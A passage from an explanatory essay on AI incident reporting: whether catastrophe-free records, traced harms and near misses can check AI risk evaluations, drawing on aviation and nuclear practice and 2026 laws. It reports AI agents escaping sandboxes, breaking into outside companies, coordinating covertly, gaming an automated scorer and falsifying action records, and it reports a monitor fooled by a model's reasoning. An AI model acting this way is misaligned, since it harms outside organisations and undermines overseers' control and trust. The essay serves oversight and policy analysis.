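(N choose k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

The last factor accounts for survival, but it doesn't contain the disaster rate α, so it drops out when someone compares possible rates, and the best-fitting rate is k/N. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also disputed the effect, though its author was "extremely uncertain". The calculation treats an observer's own survival as ordinary evidence, which not everyone accepts. Thomas's reply still seems the stronger one, because the supposed bias appears only if one fixes the disaster rate in advance.

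For most AI catastrophes, the dispute makes no difference. An event that barely counted as catastrophic under California or Illinois law would leave almost everyone alive to record it. Q is then 1, so the factor is 1 and there is no underestimate. Even for a disaster with a 10% chance of ending humanity, the factor can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The underestimate could be large only for events that would probably kill everyone.

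Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards and noted that deep history offers little evidence about most dangers that people create. Powerful AI models have existed for only a few years. If Thomas is right, we can take those years without a catastrophe at face value, but such a short record can rule out only very high rates of catastrophe. Nobody could ever record an event certain to cause extinction, so any estimate of its rate above zero has to come from evidence other than past losses.

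## When AI systems do harm, is it noticed and traced to an evaluation?

Nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe, but AI models already contribute to lesser harms. Criminals use them for cyberattacks and fraud, and people who believe a model has harmed them sue its developer. In 2026, AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into outside companies' systems while their developers were testing them. Any of these harms could be evidence against an evaluation if someone noticed it and traced it to the model.

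### Harms that leave a record

Of the harms AI systems might do, cyberattacks are the most likely to be noticed and traced to an evaluation. Victims keep system logs, insurers keep records of claims, and developers already test whether their models can break into networks. If a developer had concluded that a model gave unskilled criminals little help, a series of break-ins by unskilled criminals using that model would be evidence against the conclusion.

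Banks and police count frauds too, but a fraud is harder to match with an evaluation. The EU's code of practice has developers assess harmful manipulation, defined as manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A scam against one pensioner is weak evidence about either kind. Lawsuits cover fewer cases in more depth. A court can order a developer to hand over internal documents, possibly including unpublished test results. But people sue only if they know who harmed them, and a settlement can end the case before anyone sees the documents.

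Most of these harms are also far smaller than those the state laws address. A thousand break-ins costing $50,000 each would cause $50 million in damage. California and Illinois apply their $1 billion threshold to each incident separately, so the break-ins would not contradict any finding about catastrophic risk there. They also would not help anyone check an evaluation for biological weapons.

### Detection, comparison and prevention

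Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with a model's help. Victims might notice 600 of them, and investigators might recognise the use of AI in 120 and identify the model in 30. These numbers are invented, but the developer would probably learn of only a small part of the harm. That part would overrepresent careless attackers, who are easier to catch. If attackers became better at hiding, recorded harm could fall while real harm rose.

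Even a traced attack doesn't show what the attacker would have done without the model. If 1,000 criminals try to break into companies with a model's help and 60 succeed, but 50 would have succeeded with ordinary tools, the model added only ten break-ins. All 60 case files would describe a criminal using the model, and investigators couldn't tell from them how many break-ins it added. Comparing criminals who use AI with those who don't wouldn't reliably give that number either, because the two groups may differ in skill. Researchers can measure the model's effect properly in trials, but with volunteers and set tasks instead of real crimes.

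Prevention causes a different difficulty, because if nobody ever builds a weapon with a restricted model, that won't show whether the restrictions were needed. In a report on biological research quoted by WDBO, a US broadcaster, Anthropic says it aimed its safeguards on earlier models mostly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. It now says that "we cannot make that same assurance" about today's models, and it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on models such as Claude Fable 5.

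Removing the restrictions for the public would help to settle this, but no responsible developer would do it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic did something similar with contractors. Even if no harm came from those chats, that would be weak evidence, because contractors paid to talk to a model are not a sample of would-be attackers.

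The same article reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" dangerous actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. An attack in which the model gave significant help but could not replace an expert would have contradicted a passing result under the old wording, but not under the new one.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

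Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

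OpenAI had several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found some forbidden internet access. The leaders who later handled the company's security response did not know how significant this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

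Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack but not which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

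OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led it to investigate. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Each company had held part of the evidence, and Hugging Face would have had only its own part if a criminal had run a downloaded model on private computers.

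The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could pass tasks they could not solve. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the records. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public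 information from their report, though METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training, isolated its tests more strictly and required automatic monitoring of the reasoning its most capable agents write down as they work. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a rule that might have stopped the run of 27 June.

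### Incidents that came to light through old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, Anthropic had told its model to break into a fictional target and said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

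Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the program, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after identifying its target as real.

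In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among records that its first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. When it widened the search to less serious cases, it found visa applications on a live US government website and a false tip about a murder in Philadelphia.

| Event | Who traced it to a particular model | Time from event to discovery | Known harm |
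|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had detected an AI agent | 9 days | 41 servers breached; private code and credentials taken |
| Three Claude models enter three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest | User data and credentials taken; some records deleted |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems, January 2026 | Anthropic | About 7 months | Unauthorised access |
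| A Claude model submits 20 visa forms | Anthropic | About 4 months for the form sent in May 2026 | The State Department processed none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip, 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | 72 days | None known; a spam filter caught it |

According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model that submitted the visa forms was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted it. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the forms to August 2025, which would mean that they went unnoticed for more than a year, but Hoefer's account suggests August 2026.

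The two breached organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything. In other incidents, ordinary defences limited the harm but did not reveal that an AI was involved. The software library's security system removed the malicious program within about an hour, the police website's spam filter caught the tip, and the State Department left the incomplete forms unprocessed. Anthropic learned of the incidents only by reading its own records.

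Anthropic might have learned sooner. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen unusual activity before 23 July. The office said Anthropic had not answered that question the first time.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day its review began. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It later signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. After the October disclosures, Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A new White House task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, but PJ Media noted that the task force named no penalty for failing to do so.

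The known cases are probably a small sample. Free Press Journal, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of incidents from testing and real use, most with no known harm outside the companies. The cases OpenAI has disclosed include a breach of an Australian government website and a leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images.

### What the incidents contradicted

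The clearest error was in containment. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and considered it secure, but its agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the software. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents.

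But better containment would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online using internet access the testers had deliberately given it.

The incidents also contradicted what Anthropic had believed about its models' behaviour. In July it described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It withdrew that judgement in September, concluding that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and explained away evidence that their targets were real, and that its checks before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

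The change of mind rested partly on an experiment in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Anthropic tested two versions of Mythos 5 before release, one trained with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one trained without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now calls the decision a mistake.

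After the incidents, Anthropic built a test that resembled them, and it exposed a serious problem that earlier tests had missed. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. However, whenever a model acted harmfully in this test, it had correctly written that some part of the situation was fake, so the result may not predict what the same model would do in a real system. Anthropic expects that its tests still have other gaps.

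OpenAI's monitoring has a similar limitation. The company says its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring methods. Such monitors can also fail. One of Anthropic's flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

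The incidents did less to contradict findings about capability. Anthropic's models got in by simple means, such as exploiting weak passwords, which revealed little new about what the models could do. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in real systems, which is more impressive, but the company had been treating some of its models as highly capable in cybersecurity since February.

The breach raises doubts about what ExploitGym's scores measure. Before the breach, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task with no valid solution. Failing such a task doesn't measure ability, and some of the agents that failed went on to break into Hugging Face. METR also found that agents working together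 reached goals none could have reached alone. A test designed for isolated agents could therefore underestimate what a group can do.

The scores could also have been too high. The agents worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read a public description of a stricter scorer and expected OpenAI's to be the same.

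### Feedback about which dangers?

The case for treating these incidents as the missing feedback is stronger than their modest harm suggests. No human attacker was involved in the break-ins, so nobody has to estimate what an attacker would have done without AI. The developers had turned off many of their usual safeguards for the tests, so those safeguards did not mask the models' behavior. Investigators could trace the harm to a particular model and test because the agents' actions and written reasoning were recorded. Detection was slow and patchy, but the companies changed their tests within weeks of learning about the incidents, whereas bank regulators took years to respond to the losses of 2007–2008.

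OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and Anthropic used the same phrase for its own incidents and others that summer.

Sceptics can reply that the circumstances were unusual. The agents were trying to pass tests, some of them impossible, and no one has reported that they meant to cause harm for its own sake. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that giving the model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure. When Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack, none of its released models took part, but a version it had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. According to Free Press Journal, some OpenAI staff see the breach as a one-off.

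The large number of cases under review does not settle the argument, because it does not show how common they are relative to total use. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, which would mean 15,000 attempts in a million runs. But Anthropic designed those tests so that the model could finish its task only by escaping, and the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

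Thousands of incidents without a catastrophe also wouldn't show that catastrophes are rare. Suppose there were 30,000 incidents in a year and none led to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance that any one incident leads to a catastrophe is probably below 1 in 10,000. At 30,000 incidents a year, that still allows up to three catastrophes a year. One year without a catastrophe would give the same limit even if nobody had counted the incidents. To get a tighter limit, researchers would need to know what turns a small incident into a large one.

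The incidents are therefore strong evidence that people could lose control of AI agents, because they show that agents can get out of a sandbox, organise themselves and attack other systems without anyone telling them to. Anyone who thought those steps very unlikely should now think a loss of control more likely. The incidents didn't test whether agents could keep going after people tried to stop them, since OpenAI shut its agents down soon after tracing the attack. They also provide almost no evidence about some other dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

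This kind of evidence may also become harder to collect. Investigators traced the agents largely through records of their actions, and METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained small falsifications, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but this could also mislead a human investigator.

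## Can near-miss reports take the place of losses?

Most of the AI incidents of 2026 did limited damage, so they can be evidence about catastrophes only as *near misses*, events that could have led to serious harm but did not. Airlines and nuclear plants have collected reports of near misses since the 1970s, because crashes and reactor accidents are too rare to learn from alone. These reports have exposed dangers in both industries before a disaster, but it has proved much harder to use them to estimate how likely a disaster is.

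### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early on approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the warning to other airlines.

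The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was a response to this failure. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish a pilot. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the reports and sometimes telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt. If a report describes a danger that needs fixing, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else is responsible. The system has received more than two million reports.

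A pilot who reports gets limited protection. The FAA can't use the report as evidence against the pilot. It also waives any fine or licence suspension if the pilot broke a rule unintentionally, sent the report within ten days and has not been found in violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation, and the protection doesn't cover crimes or aircraft accidents. A pilot who unintentionally strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it promptly.

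These reports can't show how common a mistake is. NASA warns users that the number of reports of a problem is only a minimum for the number of times it happened. If pilots report 500 wrong turns on runways one year and 1,000 the next, they may have made more wrong turns, or more of them may have heard about the protection.

The system is good at finding dangers that nobody had listed. AI evaluators need this too, because they can't test for a threat scenario that everyone has overlooked.

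### How the nuclear regulator gets from an event to a probability

The nuclear industry also missed a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at about 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was at nearly full power. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

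The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. A *precursor* is an event that completes part of a chain of failures leading to core damage. The law requires plant owners to report many kinds of failure to the NRC, so the programme does not depend on voluntary reports. For each event, analysts mark the failed equipment in a model of the plant, leave everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculate the chance that enough other equipment would also have failed to cause core damage.

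In an invented example, a plant's main cooling pump breaks down. The core is damaged only if the backup pump also fails, which happens 1 time in 50, and the operators then fail to restore cooling in time, which happens 1 time in 20:

1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the chance that it would lead to core damage was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if that chance was at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The lining held, but analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, so the NRC could treat the event according to how dangerous it had been rather than how much harm it did.

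Analysts have also used precursors to challenge a prediction. A major government-sponsored study estimated in 1975 that a reactor would have about one core-damage accident in 20,000 years of operation. In the programme's first report, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) used precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 years, at least 34 times the earlier rate. A few events, including Three Mile Island, made up most of that total, and the nuclear industry argued that the estimate was far too high. Still, the two sides could argue about specific figures.

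The method works because experience can correct parts of the calculation. Core damage has been too rare to check the 1 in 1,000 figure directly, but engineers start backup pumps all the time and would soon notice if the pumps failed 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 50.

### Twenty precursors

Suppose an AI regulator received reports of 20 precursors in one year. In each, an agent got out of its sandbox and reached another organisation's systems. Analysts judge that each event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a catastrophe. These numbers are invented. The expected number of catastrophes for the year is then

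20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02

or about one every 50 years if nothing changes. This is far more informative than the bare fact that the year passed without a catastrophe. However, any error in the 1 in 1,000 carries straight through to the answer.

| True chance per precursor | Expected catastrophes a year | Average wait | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 500 years | 99.8% |
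| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 50 years | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 5 years | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 6 months | 12% |

The last column shows why correcting the estimate from observed events would take a long time. Even if the true chance were 1 in 100, ten times what the analysts assumed, the regulator would probably see no catastrophe that year. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 precursors without a catastrophe, or 150 years at this rate.

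Errors in the count matter less than errors in the chance per precursor, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 because no one has measured it. If the underlying average is 20 reports a year, the number of reports would usually vary between 12 and 29 by luck alone, which would put the answer between 0.012 and 0.029. If developers failed to notice half of their precursors, the answer would be 0.04.

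People often get that number wrong by treating the barriers as independent. A flood that stops the main pump may also stop the backup. If the backup then fails half the time instead of 1 time in 50, the chance of core damage is 1/2 × 1/20, or 1 in 40, which is 25 times higher. The problem is worse for AI agents because, unlike pumps, they can search for a way past the barriers that still work. An agent skilled enough to get through one barrier is also more likely than average to get through the next, and OpenAI's agents shared their methods with one another.

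### How near misses mislead

The belief that small accidents predict large ones goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many managers concluded that cutting the number of small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have objected that Heinrich's records no longer exist for anyone to check, and that his ratio concerned accidents of the same kind, so it can't be used to predict explosions from slips on wet floors.

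Some evidence supports the critics. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, years with more accidents overall tended to have fewer fatal ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refining processes were safe.

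An AI near miss is useful evidence about a catastrophe only if it shares some of the steps that would lead to that catastrophe. An agent that escapes a sandbox, hides its actions and copies login details has completed some of the steps towards a serious loss of control, while a model that sends the police a false tip may have completed none. The NRC's analysts can place an event on a modelled path to core damage, but nobody has an agreed model of that kind for AI.

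People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss that is relevant. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in each version, and only the ending differed. When the mission escaped failure by luck, participants rated the manager almost as highly as when nothing went wrong, and more highly than when the mission failed. In another experiment, participants steered a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on in bad weather. Those who knew the rover had come through such weather unharmed took more risks, even though everyone had the same information about the odds.

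In later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), people took more precautions if the description of a near miss drew attention to how close the harm had come. A developer's report that an agent reached a power company's network but "caused no damage" could therefore make readers less careful, while a report that only an expired password stopped the agent could make them more careful.

Near-miss counts also don't give a rate unless the total number of runs is known. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts about 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, but gives no total. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, a rough rate of 1 in 47,000. Without the total, a rise from three incidents to six could mean that the models had become more dangerous, that Anthropic had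 run twice as many tests, or that it had searched more carefully. Comparing companies by their counts would also make the one that searches hardest look the worst.

### What one event can teach

March, Sproull and Tamuz argued in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991) that organisations can learn a good deal from very few events if they examine each one closely. A single accident contains many smaller decisions and failures, and different people see different parts of it. Investigators can also ask what would have happened if some detail had been different, and so learn from accidents that nearly occurred. The NRC takes much the same approach quantitatively.

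The Hugging Face breach was one event, but it tested OpenAI's sandbox, its isolation of agents from one another, its alerts and its staff's response to them, and investigators can assess each separately. AI developers can also rerun a recorded incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, whereas an airline can't replay a crew's near miss with a mountain. Thousands of reruns would show how often the model stops rather than carrying on, at least under those conditions.

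March and his colleagues also saw the risk that a detailed story can persuade a whole organisation and still be wrong. When a pilot avoids a collision, one person may conclude that collisions are a serious danger and another that pilots are good at avoiding them, and the event supports both conclusions. Rerunning an AI incident with the supposed cause removed is a good way to find out who is right, but only for causes inside the computer, so it can't show, for example, whether a tired engineer would have ignored the alert a second time.

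### Which AI incidents must developers report?

Reporting can be voluntary, as in aviation, or compulsory, as in nuclear power. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommended using both for AI, with a separate channel for the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other industries, counts both near misses and harmful events as incidents. The main compulsory rules for AI mostly leave out near misses.

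The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, lists four qualifying outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hennis applies this list to an episode that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026, in which its agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board. The episode seems to fit none of the four, though no regulator has ruled on it. OpenAI said that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

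California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office, Jonathan Snow, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the breach did not qualify because nobody had died or suffered injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

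The second reason is weaker than the first. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exclusion belongs to this fourth category and applies only to evaluations designed to bring out such deception. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, and METR found that some agents had falsified records of their actions, so a lawyer could argue that the breach was reportable. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, not the company.

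According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to limit some categories on the list to incidents that cause harm, which removed most near misses.

New York's RAISE Act, once in force, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Because lawmakers amended it to match California's law, it will probably leave out the same near misses. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that New York should make reports easier to file and set standards for their content. They also warn that AI training can reward a model for misleading the people who investigate it.

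| Rules | What developers report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Four kinds of serious harm | 2 to 15 days | Not included |
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer | 15 days | Only the deception |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably much the same as California | 72 hours | Probably the same |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | Significant actions by an agent outside its limits | Voluntary | Included |

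California has some features of the aviation system. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the state will publish a yearly anonymised summary. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But reporting does not protect a developer from penalties the way it protects a pilot.

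In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration proposed letting the state shut down a model that posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would have to investigate after every such order and update its safety guidance. This would require the state to learn from near misses, but only those alarming enough to justify a shutdown. The proposal needs the legislature's approval.

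### The federal process

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that told developers to disclose incidents immediately, adopted its charter in mid-October 2026, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force also put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents, according to Hoefer.

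On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of such an incident. Both definitions cover training and testing, and neither requires harm to an outsider. Under this guidance, the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed weeks before the breach would have been worth reporting.

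The agencies ask companies to share information on incidents and near misses with centres at NIST (the US standards agency) and the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The day after the guidance appeared, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, gave the visa applications as an example of why it was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, a deadline that falls in February 2027.

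Companies may hesitate to report in the meantime. As Hoefer points out, other developers can learn from a candid report what to fix, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also learn what the company knew and when. Officials at a later White House meeting urged agencies to limit companies' liability for such incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. That would resemble the protection for pilots, except that pilots know the exact conditions in advance and those conditions have lasted for decades.

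Pilots also send their reports to an agency that can't punish them, whereas an AI company might reasonably wonder who else would read what it sent. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies, sits on the task force and attended that meeting. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials at the NIST centre, one of the two places meant to receive near-miss reports, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some sources feared for the centre's independence.

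On 3 December, the task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists deadlines of 31 December for hiring an outside auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls. It gives no date for the incident-reporting process, which Michael was still working on with the companies when Bloomberg last described it.

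### Two organisations that reported anyway

Some near misses became public without any of these rules. In October 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the agents looked for answers, which did not exist, on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes AI benchmarks. They probed for hidden pages, impersonated Epoch's staff and tried an SQL injection, which involves slipping database commands into a website's input.

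Trajectory then redirected the agents to a copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and returned to it twice. Nobody was harmed. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, and in its account Trajectory disclosed an embarrassing gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand from anyone their tests might affect, monitor the tests while they run and publish a full report afterwards.

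Neely thinks each organisation was candid partly because it knew the other would publish. That pressure exists only when two parties know about the same event, which was not the case for most of Anthropic's incidents. As Neely concedes, two reports are also little evidence, and both organisations gained a reputation for openness by publishing.

Trajectory had found a problem and applied a fix, but the agents defeated it. The second half of the story is more useful to someone checking an evaluation, because a report that ended with the redirection would have recorded a safeguard that worked.

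### What a report would need to contain

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations. Each corresponds to something that went wrong, or could have gone wrong, that year.

| Recommendation | How it bears on the incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI had several warnings before the breach |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The breach began during an evaluation |
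| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine |
| Make agents easier to trace to their developer | Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found its incidents in old records |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Reports could be used against the companies |
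| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Each company decided for itself what to change |

The third recommendation might have mattered most for the Hugging Face breach. According to Mission Local, the investigators from METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation either.

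None of the seven asks a developer to compare an incident with what its evaluations had predicted. Without that comparison, a report can help engineers repair a sandbox but can't show whether the test of the sandbox was any good. An invented report that did both might read like this:

> Before release, we predicted that our agents would reach the open internet without permission in fewer than 1 in 100,000 test runs. Between March and May they did so in 12 of 400,000 runs, all with the same version of the model and its cyber filters off. In nine of the 12, our network blocked the next step. In the other three, the agent tried to log in to another company's server and failed only because the server required a code sent to an employee's phone. We found all 12 by searching our records, but our monitor had raised an alert in only seven. To check the search, an outside auditor planted 50 fake escapes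 in the records, and we found 40. We have kept the records and will replace our sandbox test by 31 July.

The prediction allowed for at most four escapes in 400,000 runs, but the search found 12. If the prediction were right, 12 or more would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such periods, so it was almost certainly wrong. The search found 80% of the planted escapes, which suggests that about 15 real ones occurred, provided that real escapes are as easy to spot as planted ones. Three of the 12 agents found to have escaped went on to attack someone else, which gives a first estimate for one link in the chain. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. More reports of the same kind would narrow that range, much as routine starts do for backup pumps. The chance that an attack on one company leads to a catastrophe, which is the last link, would still be a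 guess.

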